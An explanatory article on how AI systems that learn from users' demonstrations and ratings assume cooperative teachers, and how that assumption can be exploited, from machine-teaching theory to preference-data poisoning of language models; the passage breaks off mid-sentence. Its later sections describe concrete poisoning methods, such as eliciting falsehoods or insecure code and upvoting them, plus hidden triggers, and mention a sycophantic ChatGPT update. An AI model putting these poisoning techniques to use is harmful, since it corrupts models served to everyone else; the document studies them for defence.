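# Exploiting a model's assumption that its users are cooperative teachers

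## What does it mean for a system to treat its users as cooperative teachers?

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot for young Americans that it advertised as getting smarter the more people chatted with it. Within a day Tay was posting abuse, and Microsoft took it offline. Peter Lee, then a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, wrote in a company blog post, *Learning from Tay's introduction*, that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited a vulnerability in Tay. He wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight" for this one. He did not say what the vulnerability was.

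Many AI systems learn what people want from what people say and do to them. To do this, a system needs some assumption about why people behave towards it as they do. Systems usually rely on the cooperative-teacher assumption, that people choose their behaviour to help the system learn what they want, or on a weaker version, that people pursue their goals where the system can observe them, without thinking about the system at all. Both versions treat behaviour as honest evidence of a person's goals. That is roughly true of most users, but a user with other aims can choose behaviour that teaches the system something false.

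Designers accept this exposure because the alternative, writing the goal down in advance, easily goes wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt does best by dumping and cleaning up the same dirt over and over.

### The channels

People teach these systems in four main ways. They demonstrate a task, as a driver does for a self-driving car. They pick the better of two outputs. They rate a single output with a thumbs up or down, or with a score. And they give instructions in ordinary language.

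Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one method covers all of these signals and some odder ones. The machine treats whatever the person did as a choice from a set of options, then translates each option into something the machine could do. For a comparison, the options are the two outputs on the screen. For a demonstration, they are all the ways the person could have done the task. Switching a robot off also counts as a choice, because the person could have left it running. The robot should therefore infer that whatever it was about to do was worse than stopping.

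User feedback now continues to shape chatbots and coding tools after release. OpenAI said in May 2025 that a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was among the changes that may have contributed to ChatGPT becoming sycophantic (too eager to please) after an April update. Cursor, which makes a code editor, described in March 2026 how it trains its coding agent, Composer, on live interactions with users. According to *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), researchers also look for signs of satisfaction in users' free-form comments and the length of their replies.

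*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a training method that needs no ratings. It takes the user's next message, such as a complaint that the answer ignored an instruction, and compares the probability the model assigns to each piece of its old answer with and without that message in its context. Training then reinforces the pieces that the message makes more probable. It is unsettled how much models can learn from such signals. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tried to use the content of follow-up messages from two large collections of chat logs for training, and saw gains on short questions but none on longer and more complex ones.

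### From behaviour to a goal

The standard way to get from behaviour to a goal is Bayesian updating. The system starts with a prior, a probability for each goal the person might have. It works out how likely the observed behaviour would be under each goal, multiplies the two, and rescales so that the results sum to one:

P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal)

The middle term, P(behaviour | goal), is the system's model of the human and contains all its assumptions about people. If real people behave differently, the model is misspecified, and the error will carry through to the system's conclusion about their goal.

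The usual choice for the middle term is the noisily rational human, also called Boltzmann-rational. The probability that a person takes an action is proportional to the exponential of its value to that person:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action under the goal)

The number β sets how reliably the person picks the best option. Suppose there are two options, and one is worth one unit more than the other. At β = 0 the person picks the better one half the time, at β = 1 about 73% of the time, and at β = 5 more than 99%. Jeon and colleagues derive the rule as the description that assumes the least about someone who, on average, gets within a fixed distance of the best choice. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies it to demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and the off switch.

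In these models, β is never negative, so they can represent a careless person but not one who picks the worse option on purpose.

Inverse reinforcement learning applies this kind of inference to demonstrations. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and looks for behaviour that earns a high score, while inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for the reward function that would explain it. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) explains that this approach assumes the machine only watches and the human acts as an expert working alone, ignoring the machine's need to learn.

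Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object to the second assumption using the example of teaching a robot to make coffee. Giving an expert demonstration while the robot watches is an inefficient way to teach it. A sensible teacher would show the robot where the spare coffee is and what to do when someone leaves the pot on the hot plate too long, even though an expert demonstration would include neither.

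### The assistance game

Their alternative is the assistance game, which they named cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A human and a machine act in the same world, turn by turn, and both receive the same reward. That reward depends on a hidden parameter, θ, which represents what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the machine starts with only a prior over its possible values and has to learn the rest by watching and taking part. The human has reason to teach and the machine has reason to learn, without either being instructed to, because both gain when the machine learns what the human wants.

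An example from the paper shows how teaching arises. A person and a robot make paperclips and staples, and the person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. The person first makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A person with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples, so an expert working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that assumes expert behaviour would take this as a sign of a real preference and make 90 more staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Under the optimal strategy, everyone with θ between 41/92 and 51/92 makes one of each, whereas an expert working alone would do so only at θ = 1/2.

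Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then simulated a navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. Demonstrations chosen to teach beat expert demonstrations on every measure of what the robot learned. They concluded that designers should expect users to break the expert assumption because doing so benefits them.

In the stationery example, one easy, deliberate act moved the robot from making 90 staples to making 50 of each item. A person with other purposes could influence the robot in the same way. The assistance game excludes that person by definition, since its two players share a payoff. This omission does little harm when a private assistant has a single user, because a user who misleads the assistant gets worse help. It matters when the people sending the signals are not the people the system ought to serve, as with a public chatbot, or a model that a company trains on everyone's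 ratings and then gives to everyone.

For years assistance games were too hard to solve at any useful size, and published examples had fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) solved one in the building game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. The resulting assistant cut the number of actions a simulated player needed from 245 to 179. Real players rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

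They also tested their models of the human against real players. The models that assumed people pursue reward near-optimally, including one that approximated a noisily rational human, predicted players' actions far less accurately than models fitted to recordings of just five players. So the standard models can describe people poorly even when those people are trying to cooperate.

### Training on preferences

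Most commercial language models learn what people want differently, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-documented early case, InstructGPT, which OpenAI built in three steps. First, 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked alternative answers to some 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer they would prefer. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred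 times larger.

A reward model turns preference data into a score. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, r. The link between scores and votes is usually the Bradley–Terry model, under which a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

This is the same noisily rational model of a human, with two options and β set to 1. Only the difference between the two scores matters, and an answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded votes as probable as possible under this formula, which raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's. The procedure is based on the assumption that a hidden, genuine reward produced the votes.

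Direct preference optimization reaches the same end without a separate reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) start from the usual aim of the last training step, which is to maximise reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The best possible model for that aim has an exact formula, which they rearranged to give the reward. The reward of an answer equals a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the trained model and its probability under the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. When this is put into the Bradley–Terry formula, the extra term cancels because both answers share a prompt. This leaves a loss that developers can minimise directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Each step makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less, with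 the largest changes on pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly.

None of these formulas has a term for who cast a vote or why. Using them in their basic form means assuming that a vote reflects what the voter really thinks is better. Ouyang and colleagues had some grounds for that assumption because they chose their contractors with a screening test. They also acknowledged that the result reflects the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly those contractors and the researchers. Public chatbots, by contrast, let anyone vote with a thumbs-up button.

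### Literal and pedagogic

An honest user may or may not be trying to teach, and a system can guess wrong about which. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) distinguishes a literal human, who pursues the goal without adjusting their behaviour to inform the system, from a pedagogic human, who acts partly to show the system what the goal is. A literal reader is a system that interprets behaviour as if it came from a literal human, and a pedagogic reader assumes a pedagogic human. (Milli and Dragan call these systems literal and pedagogic "robots", and other authors call the pedagogic kind "pragmatic".) Inverse reinforcement learning, in its usual form, is a literal reader. The pedagogic reader makes the cooperative-teacher assumption in full.

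In their example, a robot in a park knows that it may use the pavement and wants to find out whether it may also walk on the grass. It watches one person cross. If grass is forbidden, anyone will keep to the pavement. If grass is allowed, the literal human has no reason to favour either route and takes each half the time. The pedagogic human, knowing that the robot is watching, always takes the grass, because that is the only way to show that grass is allowed.

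Suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is allowed, and the person walks on the pavement. For the literal reader, a pavement walk has probability one half if grass is allowed and one if it is forbidden, so Bayes' rule gives (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × 1), a one-third chance that grass is allowed. The pedagogic reader assumes that a teacher who was allowed to use the grass would have done so, and puts the chance at zero. Both readers would have been certain that grass was allowed if the person had crossed it, so they disagree only about what to infer when the person stays off it.

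The word "always" simplifies the example. Milli and Dragan also give a softer rule, in which the pedagogic human picks each demonstration in proportion to how strongly it would convince a literal reader of the truth. In the park, that person takes the grass three times in four when it is allowed, and a pedagogic reader who sees a pavement walk puts the chance that grass is allowed at one fifth. Each further layer of this reasoning makes the same walk stronger evidence that grass is forbidden. If the human teaches *that* reader, and the new reader expects this, the chance falls to one seventh.

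### Why designers want the pedagogic reading

Treating users as cooperative teachers can help a system learn faster, and the gain appeared very large in an early simulation. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) describes a toy kitchen whose only ingredients are spinach, tomatoes and bread. A simulated human wants a particular dish but cannot tell the robot which, and the pair succeed only if they cook it. In one scenario, the human wants soup, but the robot initially believes the human wants salad. The human waits a turn. A robot that interprets this pause literally does not learn enough from it to correct the mistake, but one that assumes the human is teaching it infers that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, and switches to soup.

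With four possible recipes, and a robot that began with no idea which one the human wanted, the pairs cooked the right dish this often:

| Simulated human | Literal human with literal reader | Pedagogic human with pedagogic reader |
|---|---|---|
| Very noisy (β = 1) | 24% | 29% |
| Less noisy (β = 2.5) | 38% | 70% |
| Least noisy (β = 5) | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The jump from 46% to 97%, at the highest noisy-rationality setting, is worth remembering, but with some caution. Both the human and the robot differ between the two columns, so the gain comes from a matched pair and can't be credited to the robot alone. The simulated human also followed exactly the formula that the robot assumed, which no real cook does. This was also an early result in a toy domain, though Malik and colleagues later solved larger cooking games and found the same pattern. The simulated human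 took actions that were worse for the meal but better as signals, and the robot did better for the human by reading them as signals.

Fisac has since helped to show why a literal reader gets stuck. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, consider a person and a robot building one of two shapes out of blocks. At a certain point either shape needs two more blocks, one from each of them: the first shape needs both at the side, while the second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person places a block at the side. If the robot's prior belief in the first shape was b, a literal reader's new belief can rise no higher than

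2b / (1 + b)

however rational it takes the person to be. The park has the same structure, with one acceptable route if grass is forbidden and two if it is allowed. Put in b = ½ and the formula gives two thirds for "forbidden", matching the one third for "allowed" above.

If b starts below one third, the new belief stays below one half and the robot finishes the second shape, even when the person wants the first. A block on top would only have confirmed the second shape, so the person has no move that prevents the mistake. A pedagogic reader treats the side block as a signal for the first shape and, in the limit of a perfectly rational human, becomes certain of it after one move. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works whenever each goal has its own signal and sending it carries no penalty. Their evidence also comes from a toy problem.

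In *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) proved that when a teacher and a learner start from slightly different background beliefs, their best strategies change only slightly. This more general result is reassuring, but the proof assumes that both want the message to get through, so it doesn't cover differences in their goals.

The pedagogic reader's certainty is justified only if it has judged the person correctly. If someone who was allowed on the grass took the pavement without meaning to teach anything, the pedagogic reader becomes certain of something false, while the literal reader still gives the truth a probability of one in three. Milli and Dragan proved that, when the person is honest, reading a literal human pedagogically is never better than reading a pedagogic human literally. A person who wants to keep the robot off permitted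 grass can mislead either reader by staying on the pavement.

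## How can well-chosen demonstrations teach a system the wrong thing?

Someone who tries to fool a watching robot by avoiding grass they are allowed to walk on is choosing their behaviour for its effect on a learner, as a good teacher does. Computer scientists call the study of such choices machine teaching. Machine learning looks for a model that fits given data. *Machine Teaching* (Zhu, 2015) set out the reverse problem of finding the training set that best leads a given learning algorithm to a target model. The teacher can choose any target, including a false one.

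### Two examples in place of a hundred

*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with a learner that must find a threshold between 0 and 1. Each example is a number labeled "no" if it lies below the threshold and "yes" otherwise. The learner accepts any threshold that agrees with every label so far.

If the examples arrive at random, the learner's remaining uncertainty is the gap between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes". That gap is roughly 1/n after n examples, so narrowing it to 0.01 takes on the order of 100 examples. A learner that can choose which numbers are labelled halves the gap each time and needs about seven. A teacher who knows the threshold needs two. If the threshold is 0.3, the teacher shows 0.295 labelled "no" and 0.305 labelled "yes", and every threshold that fits both examples lies within 0.01 of the true one. Two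 examples would also suffice for a precision of one millionth.

A dishonest teacher can work as quickly as an honest one. If the true threshold is 0.3, a liar can teach a threshold of 0.7 by showing 0.695 labelled "no" and 0.705 labelled "yes". The learner then locates the false threshold as precisely as it would have located the true one. Only the first label is false, because 0.705 is above 0.3.

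A teacher who never lies can also do harm, though less. Suppose this teacher correctly labels 0.295 "no" and 1 "yes". A learner that guesses the midpoint will put the threshold at about 0.65. If it also expects a helpful teacher to place the two examples evenly around the threshold, it will be confident in that guess. The true threshold is still consistent with the examples, which it would not be after the lie, but it is at the far edge of the possible range, and the learner has no reason to look there.

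Zhu and colleagues write the teacher's task as an optimisation problem. The teacher chooses a training set D to minimise

distance(θ̂, θ*) + η × cost(D)

where θ* is the target, θ̂ is the model that the learner builds from D, and η sets how much the teacher minds the cost. For a schoolteacher, θ* is the truth and the cost might be the number of examples a pupil has to sit through. For an attacker, θ* is whatever suits the attacker, and the cost is the size of the changes to the data, because large changes attract notice. Zhu and colleagues present poisoning as a special case of teaching for this reason. The rule that turns D into θ̂ is the same in both, so a learner that simply runs its algorithm has no way to tell which kind of teacher it has.

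A teacher and an attacker also both need to know how the learner learns. For example, a learner might fit a line y = θx but shrink its estimate of the slope towards zero, a common precaution when data are few. From a single point (x, y) it computes a slope of xy / (x² + λ), where λ sets the amount of shrinkage. If the true slope is 1 and λ is 1, the true point (1, 1) gives a slope of one half. The teacher has to show the exaggerated point (1, 2) for the learner to get the right slope, so a false example can come from an honest teacher. But if λ is actually 2, the exaggerated point gives a slope of two thirds. A teacher or attacker who misjudges the learner therefore misses the slope they intended to teach.

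### Changing as little as possible

Real systems usually already have plenty of legitimate data, so an attacker has to counteract its effect. In *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, Mei and Zhu (2015) expected training-set attacks to become more common as cars, wearable devices and robots continued to learn while in use. Someone who can't access a system's code may still be able to supply it with data.

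Mei and Zhu describe an attacker who edits an existing training set to minimise the sum of the resulting model's distance from the one the attacker wants and the amount of editing required. This is hard in general, because the effect of any edit depends on what the learner would do with the edited data. Mei and Zhu found a simpler method for learners whose training problem is convex, meaning that any local minimum is also a global minimum. They calculated how a slight change to each data point would shift the trained model, then repeatedly adjusted the data in the direction that helped the attacker.

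One example uses the number of days each year, from 1900 to 2000, that ice covered Lake Mendota in Wisconsin. A straight line through these 101 points falls by 0.1 days a year, a sign of warming, and a hypothetical attacker wants to make it flat. The best attack depends on how the attacker measures the size of the changes. Minimizing the sum of the *squared* changes tilts the whole record slightly, while minimizing the total size of the changes alters only the last year, by a large amount. For a slope of exactly −0.1, the first attack would change no year by more than 5 days, and the second would add about 172 days of ice to the year 2000.

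Mei and Zhu suggest that analysts could defend a dataset by checking the points an attacker would most want to change, such as the extreme ones. This check would catch the 172 days but would probably miss a hundred changes of five days or fewer, each of which looks like ordinary weather.

Mei and Zhu also attacked two classifiers. One attack edited data on 1,600 wines to make alcohol look like the only feature that went with quality. The other edited data on 4,601 emails to make a spam filter ignore the word "credit", a useful clue. Both attacks reached their targets, and by Mei and Zhu's measure they took 28% and 41% less editing than simpler attacks that did equally well.

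Mei and Zhu concede that their attacker's full knowledge of the learning algorithm is a strong assumption. The attacker could also alter any record in the dataset, whereas a user can normally add only their own behaviour to the data a system learns from.

### Misleading with the truth

A user who demonstrates a task in front of a robot may not be able to falsify much, because the actions and their results are real. But the user still chooses which actions to show.

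In *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (2014), Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths modelled learners who take this choice into account. In the model, a person who knows the truth picks examples with probability

P(examples | truth) ∝ (learner's belief in the truth after seeing the examples)^α

A positive α describes a helpful teacher, and an α of zero describes someone who picks examples at random. Other researchers have used the same formula with a negative α to describe a person who can't lie but prefers the examples that leave the learner furthest from the truth.

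With α = 1, this is the softer rule that Milli and Dragan gave for the pedagogic human in the park, who takes the grass three times in four when it is allowed. With α = −1, the person instead keeps to the pavement three times in four when grass is allowed, to hide that fact. If the robot knows it is dealing with such a person and sees a pavement walk, then starting from even odds it should put the chance that grass is allowed at (½ × ¾) / (½ × ¾ + ½ × 1), or three sevenths. A literal reader would put it at one third and a pedagogic reader at one fifth. So a robot that is right about the misleader avoids most of the damage, but it learns very little, because its estimate stays close to even odds.

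True evidence misled people in an experiment by Warner, Stoess and Shafto (2011), reported in *Reasoning in teaching and misleading situations*. In their game, a boat lies behind one, two neighbouring or all three of the windows in a row. An informant who can see the boat opens two windows, and a learner bets on whether the third hides boat or water. When the boat fills all three, a teacher opens the two ends, because only the large boat can show at both. A misleader opens the middle and one end. A trusting learner who sees boat in both assumes that a teacher with a large boat would have opened the ends, so the learner bets on water behind the third window and loses.

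Thirty-two pairs of students played 48 rounds each, and the learners knew whether their partner was there to help or to trick them. With the large boat, teachers opened both ends 98% of the time and misleaders kept one end shut 99% of the time. Learners' average probability of a correct guess was 0.87 with a teacher and 0.51 with a misleader, which is about chance. Knowing that the partner was hostile kept learners from being wrong more often than right, but it did not let them work out the correct answer.

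Warner and colleagues then ran the game with new pairs without telling the learners what their partners intended. The averages were 0.80 and 0.46. Learners still rated the misleaders as deceptive, at −2.5 on a scale from −10 to 10, compared with 3.9 for the teachers. This second experiment is weaker evidence because the researchers excluded about a third of the pairs for misunderstanding the task.

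People who want to hide something also seem to prefer misleading with true statements to lying. In *A cognitive analysis of deception without lying*, Ransom, Voorspoels and colleagues (2017) asked 96 psychology students to imagine situations in which someone might have something to hide. In one, a man returns from Las Vegas after winning $2,000 at poker and losing $4,500 at other games, and his wife asks whether he gambled. Across seven such situations, 37% of the chosen answers were the full truth and 37% were true but misleading, such as "I won $2000 playing Poker". A further 15% were uninformative, and only 10% were lies. This fits earlier results from Montague, Navarro and colleagues (2011) in *To catch a liar*.

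A misleading truth only works on someone who expects help, and Ransom and colleagues tested whether deceivers allow for this. Participants played a pirate who must give an explorer a true hint about which of four treasure maps is genuine. The misleading hint suggested a wrong map, the uninformative hint favored none, and a third hint gave the answer away. In the first experiment, 120 students were less willing to use the misleading hint when it also ruled out some of the false maps, but how many of the pirate's crew the explorer believed to be deceivers made no difference. The second experiment, with 76 adults, made the explorer's attitude plainer by telling participants whether the explorer expected a hint from a teammate or an opponent. They chose the misleading hint far more often when the explorer expected a teammate. The uninformative hint was the most popular overall.

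The explorer was imaginary, and nobody in these experiments was trying to deceive a machine. But if people behave the same way towards machines, they will give misleading examples to a system known to trust its users and useless examples to one known to distrust them.

Misleading examples can be hard to recognise. In *Inferring the truth from deception*, Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2023) ran two experiments, each with about 800 people, who guessed the position of a hidden rectangle from four points marked as inside or outside it. The points came from a provider who was helpful, random, uninformative or misleading, and participants afterwards chose which of those four words described the provider. For a misleading provider, either "misleading" or "uninformative" counted as correct, so blind guessing would have been right half the time. Among participants who had been told nothing about the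 misleading provider, 5% were right in the first experiment and 3% in the second, where they saw the true rectangle after every other round. The rest thought the points were helpful or random.

A warning helped people describe the provider but improved their guesses much less. More than 80% of those warned that the provider wanted them to fail described the provider correctly. Yet they still drew rectangles as if a helper had chosen the points in the first experiment, and as if the points had been chosen at random in the second. A later article on the same game, *When a helpful bias is unhelpful* (Alister, Ransom and Perfors, 2026), concludes that people assume helpful intent unless they get explicit feedback, and that even then they adjust too little.

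### What the teacher leaves out

A learner who expects help will also draw conclusions from what a teacher *doesn't* show. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, gave preschool children a new toy with several functions. When an adult deliberately taught them one function, the children played almost entirely with that one. They explored much more widely if the adult seemed not to know the toy or broke off mid-lesson. In a second experiment, children also explored less after overhearing an adult teach another child.

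The children's inference makes sense, because a teacher who knew about other functions would normally have shown them. It also means that an adult could have deliberately hidden those functions by teaching one function well.

Some artificial learners make this inference by design. In *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (Caselles-Dupré, Chetouani and Sigaud, 2022), a simulated tutor draws coloured balls from a box to show which pairs of colours achieve a goal. Purple balls are the most common. If, five times in a row, the tutor's choices look unlikely to be random, the learner concludes that purple is irrelevant. This conclusion was correct, and it helped the learner when the tutor was trying to teach. But a tutor who kept avoiding a colour that mattered could use the same rule to make the learner conclude that the colour was irrelevant.

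Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) also built a larger version with simulated robot arms, three blocks and 35 possible goals. In an example from their paper, *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, the teacher wants the blue block next to the green one, which is already beside a red one. A careful teacher moves the green block to the blue one, so that the learner can't mistake the red block for part of the goal. The learner guesses the goal of each demonstration and stores the demonstration only if the teacher confirms the guess. A dishonest teacher could therefore mislead the learner through either the choice of demonstration or the confirmation.

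### Right and wrong models of the teacher

The formula with α gives a learner the correct response to a misleader if the learner has the right value. In *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021) tested how right and wrong assumptions about the teacher affect a machine learner.

At each step, 20 labelled examples are drawn at random. The learner reports its current predictions for them, and the teacher picks the example that should bring an ordinary learner closest to the target. An ordinary learner then adjusts its parameters to fit that example. The teacher-aware learner makes a second adjustment, towards parameters that would explain why the teacher preferred that example to the others. This second adjustment is controlled by a number β, which is zero for a teacher who picks at random and positive for a helpful one. Unlike the β of the noisily rational models,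 it can also be negative, for a teacher who tries to pick badly.

With a helpful teacher, the teacher-aware learner settled on a good answer within 2,000 steps. The tasks included classifying images, simplifying equations and inferring the rewards on an 8-by-8 grid from demonstrated moves. In most tasks, the ordinary learner made only partial progress in that time.

Yuan and colleagues then tested both learners with an adversarial teacher, which always picked the least helpful example in the batch. The ordinary learner barely improved, but the teacher-aware learner, with β now negative, kept improving steadily.

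This adversary only selects from genuine, correctly labelled examples, so the result is no evidence that the method would work against one that falsifies them. The learner had three other advantages. Yuan and colleagues set the sign of β by hand for each experiment, so the learner never had to work out whether its teacher was helpful or adversarial. The adversary picked its examples as if it faced an ordinary learner and did not adapt to one that knew it was adversarial. And the learner could see some or all of the examples the teacher had passed over, with their labels, which someone watching a demonstration rarely can. With that much information, the learner could have ignored the teacher and chosen its own examples.

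Yuan and colleagues tested what happens when a learner wrongly assumes that its teacher is helpful. First, twenty university students each taught two learners, an ordinary one and one that assumed a helpful teacher, on five small maps with good, bad and neutral tiles. At every step, the student saw ten arrows, each showing the right move from one tile, and picked the most helpful. The learner that assumed a helpful teacher learned the rewards better on all five maps. The researchers then replaced the students with a program that picked arrows at random. Although every arrow was still correct, that learner lost its advantage and its results varied much more from run to run. Yuan and colleagues attributed this to over-interpretation, because the learner inferred a purpose from choices that had none.

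### False demonstrations in a crowd

A false demonstration can do more harm when the system assumes people are more reliable. Suppose a robot is trying to infer whether a person's goal is A or B, and each demonstration is a choice between two options. One option is worth one unit more if the goal is A, and the other is worth one unit more if the goal is B. Under the noisily rational model, a choice that favours B multiplies the robot's odds on B by e^β, where β is how reliable the robot assumes the person is. This factor is 2.7 when β = 1 and 148 when β = 5. A designer who raises β so that the robot learns quickly from a competent user also lets a single false demonstration shift the robot's beliefs further.

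In a crowd, honest mistakes help the attacker. If 100 honest people want A and are as noisy as β = 1 implies, about 73 of them will demonstrate A and 27 will demonstrate B by accident. Another 47 people who deliberately demonstrate B can then make B the majority, 74 to 73, although they make up less than a third of the crowd. If the honest people were as reliable as β = 5 implies, it would take about 99 attackers. The attack requires many people in both cases because each demonstration here counts equally. The lake attack needed just one altered year because a straight-line fit puts no limit on the influence of an extreme value.

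Many people who mislead a machine will only be trying to get their own way. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) extends the assistance game to several people who want different things from one robot. Each person first demonstrates, and the robot then acts on some rule that combines the demonstrations. A person's total payoff is

weight × (value of their own demonstration) + (value to them of what the robot does)

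If the weight is small, people lose little by demonstrating something they don't want in order to pull the robot towards something they do. Someone who mildly prefers staples might make only staples, to offset a colleague who likes paperclips. The paper adapts a theorem from voting theory to show that few rules prevent this. When the robot's rule can involve chance and people can choose from a wide enough range of demonstrations, only two kinds of rule (or a lottery between them) always give each person a best demonstration that doesn't depend on what the others do. One kind restricts the robot to two possible courses of action, and the other lets a single person choose what the robot does.

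A few months later, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in a second paper with the same main title, described a way to avoid this problem. They call a game "collegial" if people obtain enough of the total reward through their own actions. In a sufficiently collegial game, a person who gives a misleading demonstration loses more reward from their own work than they can gain from the robot, so they do best by working as they really prefer, whatever the others do. The robot can then infer their preferences from their work. This works without putting one person in charge or limiting the robot to two courses of action.

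"Enough" can be a lot, as the single-user stationery example suggests. A person with a very slight preference for staples gave up 0.02 on their own items to gain 4.1 on the robot's. For plain expert work to be the better choice, the person would have to make that sacrifice more than 205 times, producing over 410 items of their own while the robot makes 90 or 100. People with weak preferences lose very little by sending false signals, and robots are most useful when they do most of the work.

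Fickinger and colleagues' result also depends on people caring about what they produce while they demonstrate. A vandal who wants neither paperclips nor staples loses nothing by making the wrong ones, and someone who rates a chatbot's answer loses only the time it takes to click.

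## How can false ratings change a trained model?

A false vote takes one click, but it can change the answers that everyone else gets. The developer relies on users' good faith at every step of the process. It assumes that a user's prompt is a real request and that the user's vote reflects their opinion of the model's answer. It then pools many users' votes and expects the errors to cancel out, which won't happen if people deliberately cast false votes in the same direction. Finally, the developer trains a model to fit the pooled votes and releases it to people who never voted.

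### What a vote does to a score

In the Bradley–Terry formula, the votes on two answers determine the gap between their scores. If 80 out of 100 people prefer answer A to answer B, the gap that makes those votes most probable is log(80/20), or about 1.4 points in A's favour.

Fitting the formula this way assumes that all 100 people are reporting the same underlying preference, with some random error, and that nobody is voting to influence the result. Suppose another 60 people prefer A but vote for B to mislead the model. The count is then 80 to 80 and the fitted gap is zero, so the reward model rates the two answers as equally good, just as it would if the voters were honestly divided.

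A designer could write a formula that allows for motive. If a share h of voters choose B whatever they think, and the rest prefer A with probability p, then

P(vote for A) = (1 − h) × p

Setting h to 60/160 gives the true p of 80%. But h = 0 and p = 50% fit the same votes equally well, so the developer can't tell from the votes on this pair which values are right. They would need to know something about the voters, such as how each voted on other questions.

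Training reaches the fitted gap in small steps, and surprising votes cause larger steps. If the current scores give A a 95% chance of winning, another vote for A raises the gap by 0.05 units, while a vote for B lowers it by 0.95. This is a sensible way to learn from honest people, because surprising votes are the most informative. But it also means that a false vote for B moves the gap 19 times as far as an honest vote for A.

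### Voting for an imaginary animal

*The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) summarises several early studies, from 2023 and 2024, which showed that false preference data could change a language model. Rando and Tramèr planted a hidden trigger that made a model produce prohibited content. An attack called RankPoison flipped votes to make a model's answers longer, and another, by Baumgärtner and colleagues, added false records to change a model's attitude to particular subjects. In tests with PoisonBench, a 2024 benchmark described in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025), even small amounts of false preference data had effects. These attackers had more access than a chatbot's users, because they could alter stored votes or supply the answers themselves.

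In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) limited their attacker to what an ordinary user can do, which was to choose prompts and vote on answers that the model wrote. They list three common reasons to think such a user is harmless: other people's votes should dilute the false ones, preference training is supposed to change a model's tone more than its knowledge, and users can't write the answers that the model trains on.

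A user can vote for a falsehood only after the model has produced it. The attacker therefore worded requests so that the model would sometimes state the falsehood and sometimes give an ordinary answer, and voted for the falsehood. Among models with 7 billion parameters, Zephyr complied with these requests 68% of the time and Qwen 2.5 did so 47% of the time. GPT-5, the only commercial model in this test, complied 43% of the time, but Hillel and colleagues did not train it on the votes.

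They trained the smaller models mainly with Kahneman–Tversky optimization, a method that uses single thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes and needs no pairs. Like direct preference optimization, it scores an answer by r, the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's new and old probabilities. It compares r with a baseline z, which measures how far the model has drifted overall, and minimises

1 − σ(vote × strength × (r − z))

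where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the vote is +1 or −1. A thumbs up therefore makes an answer more probable and a thumbs down makes it less probable. This too is a literal reading of the vote.

Each main experiment used 2,000 training items. Of these, 200 represented the attacker's votes and 1,800 came from a public collection of ordinary preference data. In the first experiment, the false votes favoured statements about a "wag" or a "drizzle", invented animals that supposedly live in the African jungle. Zephyr chose the false statement in 5% of two-option questions before training and 51% afterwards. The latter figure rose to 65% if the attacker's requests had also included the kind of question used in the test.

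Other votes favoured false financial news, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index. Zephyr's choice of false news rose from 34% to 80.7%. A third set of votes favoured code that skips a standard security check on web connections. After training on 200 false votes, Zephyr gave the attacker's answer this often:

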